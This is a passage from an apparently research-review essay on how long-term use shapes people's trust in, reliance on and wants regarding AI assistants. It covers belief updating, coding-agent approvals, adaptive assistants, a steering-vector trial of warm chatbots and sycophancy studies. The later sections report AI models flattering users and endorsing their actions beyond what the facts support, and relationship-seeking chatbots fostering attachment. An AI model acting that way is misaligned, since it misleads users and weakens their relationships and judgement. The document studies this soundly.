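The earlier analysis also found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. Its benchmark is a count like Guo and Yang's, but weights successes and failures equally. For example, someone who starts at 80%, with a belief worth ten observations (a = 8, b = 2), should drop to 8/11, or 73%, after one failure. The slope relating people's reports to this benchmark was 0.494, where 1 would mean that the reports moved as far as the benchmark and 0 that they did not respond to it.

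Biswas and colleagues point out that very different behaviour could produce the same average. Everyone might move about half as far as they should, or some reports might move all the way while others stay put. To separate these possibilities, they used a model in two parts, both based on the gap between what happened and what the person expected:

gap = outcome − prior belief

The gap is the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, minus the person's belief. For a belief of 0.8, the gap is 0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure. The first part of the model, called the "gate", uses the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, to predict whether the person changes her report at all. The second part covers only the reports that changed, and uses the gap with its sign to predict how far and in which direction they moved.

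The relationship was clear in both parts. For the person at 0.8, the results of the first part imply that the odds of changing her report are about 2.2 times as high after a failure as after a success. In the second part, each extra 0.1 of gap went with about two more points of movement on the 100-point scale.

People did not change their reports after 67.3% of trials. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, almost as steep as the benchmark. The average of 0.494 therefore combines many reports that did not change with a smaller number that changed a good deal. The slope of 0.949 doesn't prove that people learn almost perfectly once they respond, because leaving out every unchanged report is bound to favour large changes.

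Some participants never changed their reports within a task in any of the 30 trials. On average, the feedback they saw was as surprising as everyone else's. Their beliefs began an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and ended just as far away. The other participants' beliefs began 30.5 points away and ended 21.1 points away.

These results support parts of both views. People who revised their reports became better calibrated, as the learning account predicts, but an unfounded first impression could last through ten rounds of feedback. People were less likely to change their reports when their belief in the AI was already high, which would help excessive trust persist. However, leaving reports unchanged preserves low trust as well as high trust, and cannot by itself make trust rise.

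Biswas and colleagues also warn that a person's belief may change without their report changing. Someone whose estimate slips from 80 to 78, for example, may not bother to move the slider. Participants changed their reports less often after the first three trials of a task, perhaps because their first impressions had hardened or because they were getting bored.

### Handing over personal judgements

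People also ask assistants questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether to leave a partner. Nobody can confirm the answer afterwards, as the experimenters could with grammar. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people ask an AI to make such judgements for them. In an "oracle" request, the user asks for the judgement itself, for example whether a manager was unfair to criticize them. The user could instead ask what might make the criticism fair or unfair, and then decide for themselves. The team used a language model to sort the prompts, and its labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators.

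Cheng and colleagues analysed about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. To follow the same people over time, they also used about 140,000 messages from the chat histories of 52 volunteers, written between December 2022 and August 2026. Among a volunteer's personal questions, the odds that a question was an oracle request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. At that rate, if oracle requests made up half of someone's personal questions at the start, they would make up 58% after one year and 73% after three.

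However, oracle requests did not clearly grow as a share of everything the volunteers asked, partly because the volunteers less often asked the AI to write personal messages, which Cheng and colleagues also count as oracle requests. In WildChat, which covers a little over a year, the share did not rise even among personal questions. The volume of use grew faster than these shares, with the volunteers sending about twice as many messages each year and making about 2.3 times as many oracle requests.

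Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common type of request, and people tended to underestimate how often they asked for a judgement. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they wanted to make fewer oracle requests. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people consciously decided to delegate because they had found the AI's judgement to be good.

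For some users, habit is a more likely explanation for growing trust than better grounds for it. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, 11 participants described using it more often as their trust grew. One said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically".

The assistant's behaviour also affects how often people make oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which people used a flattering, challenging or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one, but the trends over time did not differ. The models behind commercial chatbots changed several times between 2022 and 2026, so the volunteers' histories can't show how much of the increase came from changes in the users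 rather than the AI. The team also did not observe whether people followed the answers.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Coding agents leave a clearer record of how much users check, because they ask for permission to act. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Early in 2026, its default settings required users to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

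Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's researchers conclude that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve every step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, which fits this explanation.

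But when users stop approving individual steps, there is more unapproved work to interrupt, so they may interrupt more often without catching as many mistakes as before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. And programmers who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so experience may not explain all of the difference between them and beginners.

Asking for approval may not achieve much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, although they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests. To test whether they had, an outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused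 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is some of the most direct evidence that people check less with repetition even when they have no better reason to trust what they approve. But it only covers attention within one session, and boredom may explain it without any rise in trust. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automatic safety check to replace most manual approvals. It made that check the default for most individual and team subscribers the same month, so the February figures are for a product that has since changed.

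### Could better models have earned the trust?

A defender of the learning account can reply that people delegate more because assistants have improved. Anthropic's data on its own staff fit this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a separate Anthropic study of its employees, many engineers described starting with simple tasks and gradually handing over more complex ones. They tended to delegate work that was easy to check or where mistakes mattered little, and most employees said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

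Better models may not account for all of the extra delegation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas Anthropic's researchers would have expected a jump at each new model release if capability were the only cause. They suggest that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed.

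The reply is most convincing for programming, where users can run the code and see whether it works. It explains much less about the DeepMind trial, in which even a chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions seemed more competent as the days passed. Models may well give better advice on personal questions than they did in 2022, but users have few ways to tell. If their trust has grown out of habit, it may happen to be appropriate for a better model, but it would not necessarily fall if a later update made the advice worse.

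## Does longer use bring reliance into line with reliability?

If users learn from experience how far to trust an assistant, long-time users should accept fewer of its wrong answers and more of its right ones. If repeated use simply makes people more trusting, they should accept more of both. Researchers have found some evidence of each pattern. Which one appears depends little on length of use and more on whether users find out which answers were wrong, when the mistakes happen, and how well the users could do the task without help.

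### Finding out which answers were wrong

The experiments by Jones and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. Participants who saw the correct answers took a consistently right assistant's advice in 67% of cases and a consistently wrong one's in 21%. Those who did not see the answers took the right assistant's advice in 38% of cases and the wrong one's in 48%.

These results don't quite fit either view of trust. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They did not start out cautious and come to rely on the good assistant as they saw it succeed. Over five conversations, feedback mainly protected people from the bad assistant.

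When people get no feedback on a model's accuracy, how often it agrees with them can affect how much they rely on it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. Nobody learned how accurate the model was. Most people felt confident about the first 20 of the 30 cases, though some of their confident predictions were wrong. The model agreed with the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of those 20 cases, depending on the group, and the groups then differed in how much they relied on it in the last ten.

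Judging a model by agreement is sensible for people who are good at the task. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the user and the assistant make their mistakes independently. If the user is right a fraction p of the time and the assistant a fraction q, then:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

| How often the user is right | Agreement with an assistant that is right 60% of the time | Right 80% | Right 95% |
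|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% | 41% |

A user who is right 90% of the time agrees noticeably more often with a better assistant. Someone who is guessing agrees with every assistant half the time, so they can't use agreement to judge which is better, and someone who is usually wrong agrees least with the best one. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy if the user's mistakes and the assistant's aren't independent. Lu and Yin warn that people may over-rely on models that share their biases, and an assistant that always agreed with its user would look accurate to anybody.

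In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told people that the model had been either 50% or 80% accurate on the first 20 cases. Reliance then depended mostly on that figure rather than on agreement.

Even with feedback on every answer, people may not adjust their reliance correctly when an assistant's reliability changes gradually. Researchers at Dalhousie University asked people to judge whether pictures split 51 to 49 contained more orange or more blue, with recommendations from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points.

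In the first of these experiments, reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), people received no direct feedback, and trust fell in both groups. According to a post by the university's Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, trust kept falling even after the improving aid had become 100% reliable. The lab suggests that people dismissed the aid early and then stopped checking whether it was any good.

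Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the experiment but had people give their own answer before they saw the aid's. This time trust stayed roughly level in both groups. When the aid's answer differed from theirs, people tended to switch to it more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse. The two groups differed clearly, although neither trend was statistically significant on its own.

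People's reliance followed the aid's reliability slightly, even though they received no feedback and their trust did not visibly change, possibly because they had some sense of the right answer themselves. As the aid improved, they were wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with it, and they may have felt less sure of their answers in those cases. If so, they were judging individual recommendations without revising their opinion of the aid.

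Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then showed 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Trust stayed level again, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability, and the group that began with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout. This fits poorly with the learning view, because both groups saw the aid succeed 225 times and fail 75 times over the 300 trials. If trust followed a running count like Guo and Yang's, the two groups would have started far apart and converged by the end.

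People's final answers were more accurate when the aid was more reliable, which Holland and Neyedli take to mean that people kept depending on it. This doesn't show that people adjusted their reliance, since someone who accepted a constant share of the recommendations would also do better with a better aid. Eighty people may also be too few to reveal a modest change in trust, and a ten-point step in reliability is hard to notice when outcomes vary by chance.

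Feedback therefore seems to help people tell an excellent assistant from a terrible one, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice when an assistant slowly gets better or worse. This second task is harder, and people may face it when a developer updates their assistant every few months.

### Early mistakes and late ones

A running count also ignores the order of events, but the Dalhousie participants seem to have given extra weight to what they saw first. Patricia Kahr studied this in her doctoral dissertation at Eindhoven University of Technology, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which combines four experiments and a field study.

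In one experiment, 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after receiving an AI's advice (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024, *The Trust Recovery Journey*). The AI made a mistake either early or late in the series. People's trust ratings fell after the mistake in both cases, but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only when the mistake came early, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

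Such tolerance is reasonable if the late error is a fluke, but it delays the user's response if the error is the first sign that an update has made the AI worse. A user who has seen only one error can't tell which it is.

*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes a similar recovery with a language model. In the experiment, 68 people received answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer contained an error. Trust dropped immediately, then recovered, quickly at first and more slowly later. One group saw confidence scores, another saw an explanation of what the system could do, and a third could give feedback. None of these worked better than the others, though with about 23 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

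Two more experiments in Kahr's dissertation also used legal cases. The first, *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations sounded human. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, sums up this work as showing that accuracy, explanation type and the timing of errors all affect trust. In the fourth experiment, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed.

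In Kahr's studies, early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. As people became familiar with an AI, they tolerated more of its errors, and Kahr cautions that the resulting recovery in trust may not always be appropriate. Zhang's doctoral thesis at the University of Munich also found that over-reliance was more likely after repeated interactions and when decisions were hard. These results partly support the rival view, but the anchoring was temporary, so experience also corrected some first impressions.

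Kahr also found that trust and reliance are related but followed different paths over time. So if users' trust ratings recover after an error, a developer can't assume that users have gone back to using the assistant as they did before, or that the error had changed how they used it.

For the field study *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and her co-workers interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system over time, though they clearly pointed out its flaws. Frequent attempts to improve the system hindered this trust, because the experts found it harder to understand and control when it kept changing. An update can therefore make a system more accurate but also make it harder for users to predict where it will fail.

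The experts also overrode correct decisions by the system to protect their colleagues' well-being. The most efficient delivery plan can still leave a driver with an exhausting day. A planner who changes it for that reason is pursuing a goal that the system's definition of a correct plan leaves out, not misjudging the system's reliability. The usual measure would still count each of these overrides as under-reliance. For tasks like this, researchers can't say whether reliance is appropriate until they know what the user is trying to achieve.

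### What the user could do alone

How much someone should rely on an AI assistant also depends on how well they do the task without it. Suppose a bookkeeper sorts invoices correctly 85% of the time. Her AI assistant is right 80% of the time, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If she accepts them all, she relies on it too much, because she would do better alone. If her own accuracy falls to 70% after two years of this, accepting every answer becomes her best policy. Her reliance is then appropriate, even though the assistant hasn't improved and she has learned nothing about it.

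Loss of skill also makes mistakes harder to notice. The calculation for Lu and Yin's experiment shows that as a user's own accuracy falls towards chance, her agreement with an assistant is weaker evidence of its accuracy. People who stop practising may therefore lose their best way to judge an assistant when they get no feedback.

Regular use might instead teach people the task, particularly if the AI explains where they went wrong. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, looked for such learning among 52,251 players on the chess site Lichess. After a game, players could ask a chess program far stronger than any human to assess every move and show them better ones. The site doesn't record who requested a review, so they used games against bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request. They analysed about 403,000 games, stopping at each player's fiftieth, and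 scored the accuracy of the player's moves from 0 to 100.

Reviewing losses and reviewing wins were associated with opposite changes in later play, so reviews appeared to have no effect overall. Each review of a lost game was associated with an increase of 0.05 points in later accuracy, and each review of a won game with a decrease of 0.05. Even the benefit was small, since at that rate a player would have to review 20 losses to gain one point, and the average score was 88.

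Keen players review more losses and improve faster, so the reviews may not have caused the gain. To separate the effect of reviewing from that of keenness, Riedl and Bogert used differences in players' opportunity to review, such as whether a player had discovered the feature yet and how many games other people had reviewed that day, which falls when the server has problems. After this correction, reviewing had zero effect, for wins and losses alike. The correction is open to question because keen players probably discover the feature sooner. But the uncorrected gains were so small that the main conclusion hardly depends on the correction.

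The chess study shows that access to excellent feedback doesn't necessarily make people better, and that many don't use it. Only 29% of players reviewed any of their first 50 games. Players were about twice as likely to review a win (21%) as a loss (11%), although it was reviews of losses that seemed to help. If users of AI assistants are as reluctant to look into what went wrong, many will miss feedback that they could easily get. The study doesn't show that using AI makes people worse, since the players received advice only after their games and still had to find every move themselves.

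Reviews also made players more alike. Players who had used more of them were more likely to repeat a recent opening. The variety of openings across the site fell after Lichess released updates that affected the review feature, and rose after unrelated updates. If the same happens with other tasks, people who have learned from an AI will agree with it more often, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that the AI is right.

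De Jong cites two similar findings about language models. In one experiment, access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them. In another, people did better at a task with a language model's help but became overconfident about how well they had done. These findings suggest that a good assistant can improve the work without improving the user's judgement, leaving the user less able to spot the assistant's mistakes than the quality of the work would suggest. Neither finding shows skill declining over months.

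### Adapting the assistant to the user's trust

Developers could try to correct reliance while people use an assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested assistants that change their behavior when a user's trust is very high or very low. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

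Trust had a large effect on how doctors handled disagreements with the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

The adaptive assistant showed an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance by adding the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced this total by 9 to 38%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the counter-arguments reduced it by 19 to 36%.

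Those experiments used a simulated AI whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They then tried the combined method with a real but small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The results cover problems on which the person and the model at first disagreed:

| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
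| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements for such a simple change, though people with high trust still accepted more than two in five of the wrong answers. The comparison is also imperfect, because the moments of high trust in the two groups may have involved different kinds of people or problems. The researchers assigned people to the assistants at random, but a person's trust at any moment depended partly on what the assistant had already shown them.

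The main measurable drawback was delay. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could decide, and the wait itself may explain some of the benefit. In a separate test, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Telling people with low trust that the AI was thinking, for the same ten seconds, made no real difference. Someone who makes 100 such decisions a day and always trusts the AI highly would wait about 17 minutes a day. De Jong points out that employers who reward speed may not accept such delays, especially if a competing product has none.

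Always showing explanations worked less well than adapting them to users' trust. It made the doctors' decisions less accurate, and in one of the science experiments, people with low trust rejected more correct answers than they did without explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations and stopped believing them.

An assistant outside the laboratory would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to do this from each person's past answers and the AI's successes. Their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and none of the methods identified moments of very high or very low trust well. The intervention also depends on the level of trust, not on whether it is justified, so a user who rates her trust in an excellent assistant at 10 would get counter-arguments she doesn't need.

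All of these tests lasted a single session, and every participant learned the correct answer each time, so they don't show whether the method works for people who get no feedback, who probably need it most. De Jong expects people to get used to prompts and dismiss them without thinking, as they do with security warnings. This is plausible, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A person who reflects only when the software prompts her may also lose the habit of doing so unprompted.

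### What a decisive long study would measure

To find out whether long use improves reliance, researchers would have to follow the same people for perhaps a year and record separately how often they accept right and wrong answers. Trust ratings or overall acceptance rates wouldn't be enough. The researchers would also need to know how accurate the assistant was on each kind of task, and to keep it the same except when they changed it deliberately, so they couldn't use a commercial assistant that changes without notice.

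Researchers should randomly choose which users learn the outcomes. If the learning view is right, people who get feedback should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The clearest support for the rival view would be if people who get no feedback accepted more and more wrong answers from an unchanged assistant. Halfway through, researchers could make the assistant somewhat worse at one task and measure how long each group takes to notice. They could also vary whether people meet their first serious error in the first week or the third month.

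Skill should be measured separately. Participants would take tests without the assistant at the start and every few months, and a comparison group would do the same work unaided throughout. Otherwise, researchers couldn't distinguish users who had learned to rely on a good assistant from users who had become too unskilled to work without it. The tests should also include finding mistakes in the assistant's answers, because someone might still be able to do a task slowly by hand but have lost the habit of checking.

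Such a study would have to be large. Someone who makes 20 requests a week of an assistant that is right 95% of the time will get about 50 wrong answers a year, or 12 or 13 a quarter, which is too few to show whether that person has changed. Asking people for their own answers before they see the assistant's could also change the result. In the Dalhousie experiments, trust fell when people just saw the aid's advice, but stayed level when they had to answer first. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking for people's own answers on only a small random sample of requests.

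## The view that using an assistant changes what people want

Users could become excellent judges of how reliable their assistant is and still change in other ways. After a year of asking a chatbot for advice, a woman may want it more often, enjoy it less, and find it more of an effort to explain her problems to her sister, even if she knows exactly how good the advice is and isn't mistaken about anything else.

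According to this view, it is normal for using an assistant to change what people want, because people acquire many of their wants by doing things. Someone who takes up running starts to miss it on rest days, and someone who gets used to quiet evenings at home turns down invitations she would once have accepted. An assistant that answers at any hour and never loses patience could easily have similar effects.

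In its strongest form, the view holds that use changes how much people want both the assistant and the friends, experts and unaided effort it competes with. A company that tries to give its users what they want would then be responding partly to wants its own product had created.

### How use could change wants

The simplest mechanism is habituation, in which people respond less to a pleasure the more often it recurs. A chatbot's jokes may delight a user on the first day and bore him by the third week. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and find being without it unpleasant, even if the conversations have become dull.

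Choosing between options may also change how people value them. Psychologists have long reported that after people choose between two things they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. A man who talks to a chatbot instead of ringing his brother might tell himself that his brother wouldn't have understood, which makes it easier to choose the chatbot next time.

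Using an assistant can also change norms, meaning what people think is normal to expect or acceptable to do. Someone used to instant, attentive replies may start to find a friend's distracted answer rude. Some participants in the DeepMind trial reported becoming less comfortable with human advisers, which may be an example.

Expectations may also carry over from one chatbot to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 110 people who already used AI companions, which are chatbots for lasting personal relationships. They talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. The study included no one without a companion, so some of the convergence may just reflect growing familiarity with the new chatbot.

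### Liking and wanting

Habituation and attachment can have opposite effects on a person. To describe this, psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a man may keep scrolling through his phone's feed long after it has stopped amusing him. In addiction to drugs or gambling, wanting something without liking it can ruin someone's life. More often it just takes up time that they could have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

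The distinction between liking and wanting affects how developers should read their data. Ratings mostly reflect how much users liked an answer, while return visits show that they wanted to come back. If users come to want the assistant more without liking it more, a developer who looks only at ratings will miss their growing attachment, and one who looks only at return visits may mistake it for satisfaction.

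### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting separate when people use a chatbot repeatedly. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race. Between April and June 2025, participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

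The chatbot was the language model Llama 3.1 70B, in five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and sociable. The team used thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one avoiding it, to find a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) that made relationship-seeking replies more likely. They added this direction at half or full strength to make two relationship-seeking versions, and subtracted it to make two relationship-avoiding ones. The fifth version was the unaltered model.

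The relationship-seeking versions made jokes, expressed simulated emotions, described experiences they could not have had, and showed interest in the user. The team could have produced similar behaviour with written instructions, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

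Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to the versions. They also randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

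| What participants rated | Lead of the relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | 11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful it was, whole month | 0.2 points (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |

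People liked the relationship-seeking chatbots much more than the relationship-avoiding ones at first, but most of this advantage disappeared. About half of the loss came from people getting used to the relationship-seeking chatbots, whose ratings of how engaging they were fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from people growing to enjoy the relationship-avoiding chatbots, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session.

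Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly through separation distress, the sadness participants reported each week when their conversations ended. This distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this decline was also faster with the more relationship-seeking versions.

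Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Participants who had become attached would be distressed at that point. But they were also now answering about the end of the trial, which is a bigger loss than the start of a weekend, so the rise doesn't prove that attachment had been building steadily.

As a check on what people said, the team let them spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. About 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had only one session, but the team had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. The relationship-seeking versions did not receive clearly more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who did, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

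The last row of the table is the closest result to a change in what people want, because the question was about AI companionship in general. After four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future (uncertainty range 3.2 to 8.5). A month after a single session, the difference was 1.3 points and could easily be chance, so repetition seems to matter. Discussing emotional topics for four weeks had a slightly larger effect than the chatbot's manner, at 7.5 points. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

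Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the model's warmth was at half strength. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at full strength to the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased over that period. The typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered Llama and the half-strength version, so ordinary assistants were moving towards the level with the largest effects.

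### How many people want it more and like it less

Kirk and colleagues also grouped participants by how each person's ratings had changed. Liking and wanting both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%, while 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The other 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the team regards as a sign that dependency may be forming.

That share covers all five versions and is less alarming than it sounds. Overall, wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

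The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more ended up wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. When people also discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, as users of AI companions probably do, the figure was one in 11. A one-sided test for an increase gave p = 0.025 for the one-in-23 figure, which is moderate evidence. But even a small increase would affect many people if it held for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

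Stronger attachment with less excitement isn't necessarily bad, since long marriages often develop the same way and few people would call them dependency. Kirk and colleagues argue that dependency differs from healthy attachment in what people get from the relationship, so they measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. Relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, with uncertainty ranges that exclude all but small benefits or harms.

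The conversations put people in a slightly better mood, but this effect faded too. People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than the single-session group, whereas the policy debaters were better off than that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. This comparison is not randomized either, so the idea needs a proper test.

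### Why first-session ratings overstate later approval

Developers mostly collect preferences in single sittings, and the trial suggests how large an error this can cause. A developer who asked people to rate the chatbots after one session would find that they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagingness. Four weeks later, the same people would rate them only four points higher. A model trained on the first ratings would be warmer than its regular users turn out to want.

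The first ratings are accurate for the first session but misleading as a forecast, because they include the pleasure of novelty and leave out the appeal that a plainer manner gains with time. They exaggerate the difference between the versions, though people still found the relationship-seeking ones more engaging in the twentieth session. If both trends continued in a straight line, the relationship-avoiding versions would catch up after about 11 more sessions, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

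Ratings of helpfulness were much more stable. Users rated the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions about equally helpful in the first session, and this did not change, so a developer who had asked only about helpfulness would have reached the same conclusion on either date. But the trend depended on the topic, and helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones.

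### Assistants that take the user's side

An assistant can also appeal to people by agreeing with them. Researchers call this sycophancy when the agreement or flattery goes further than the facts support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The news site The Decoder describes one case where someone left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

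Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half had an AI that took their side. Afterwards, on seven-point scales, these people rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the others did. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. When 804 other people read an AI's response to an imagined conflict, the differences were larger (2.07 and 1.34 points).

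In both experiments, people thought the flattering answers were better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. Their willingness to return matters most for the view that using an assistant changes what people want, because people who come away less inclined to make up with a friend and more inclined to consult the AI may need the AI more the next time they quarrel. A version of the paper with three experiments appeared in *Science* in 2026.

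It is hard to say how much of the effect comes from flattery, because the comparison group in the imagined conflicts read a response that agreed with the human consensus that the person was in the wrong. That criticism may have made the group more apologetic than they would have been without any AI. Much of the change is also in what people believe, since someone who becomes convinced she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologize, whatever she wants from the friendship.

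*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When first asked, people wanted understanding and recognition from someone close to them far more than from an AI, but expected equally practical advice from both. Yet after conversations with the flattering AI, people rated it higher than the neutral one on understanding and recognition, and no better on practical advice. The flattering AI was therefore competing with friends and family to provide the support people had said they preferred to get from them.

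In an experiment with 592 people, one conversation with the flattering AI changed how people felt about discussing their problem with a friend, partner or relative. They expected that it would take more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

The longest experiment ran for three weeks early in 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those given an AI had 12 conversations with it, many of them about doubtful plans such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those given the flattering AI than among those given the neutral one.

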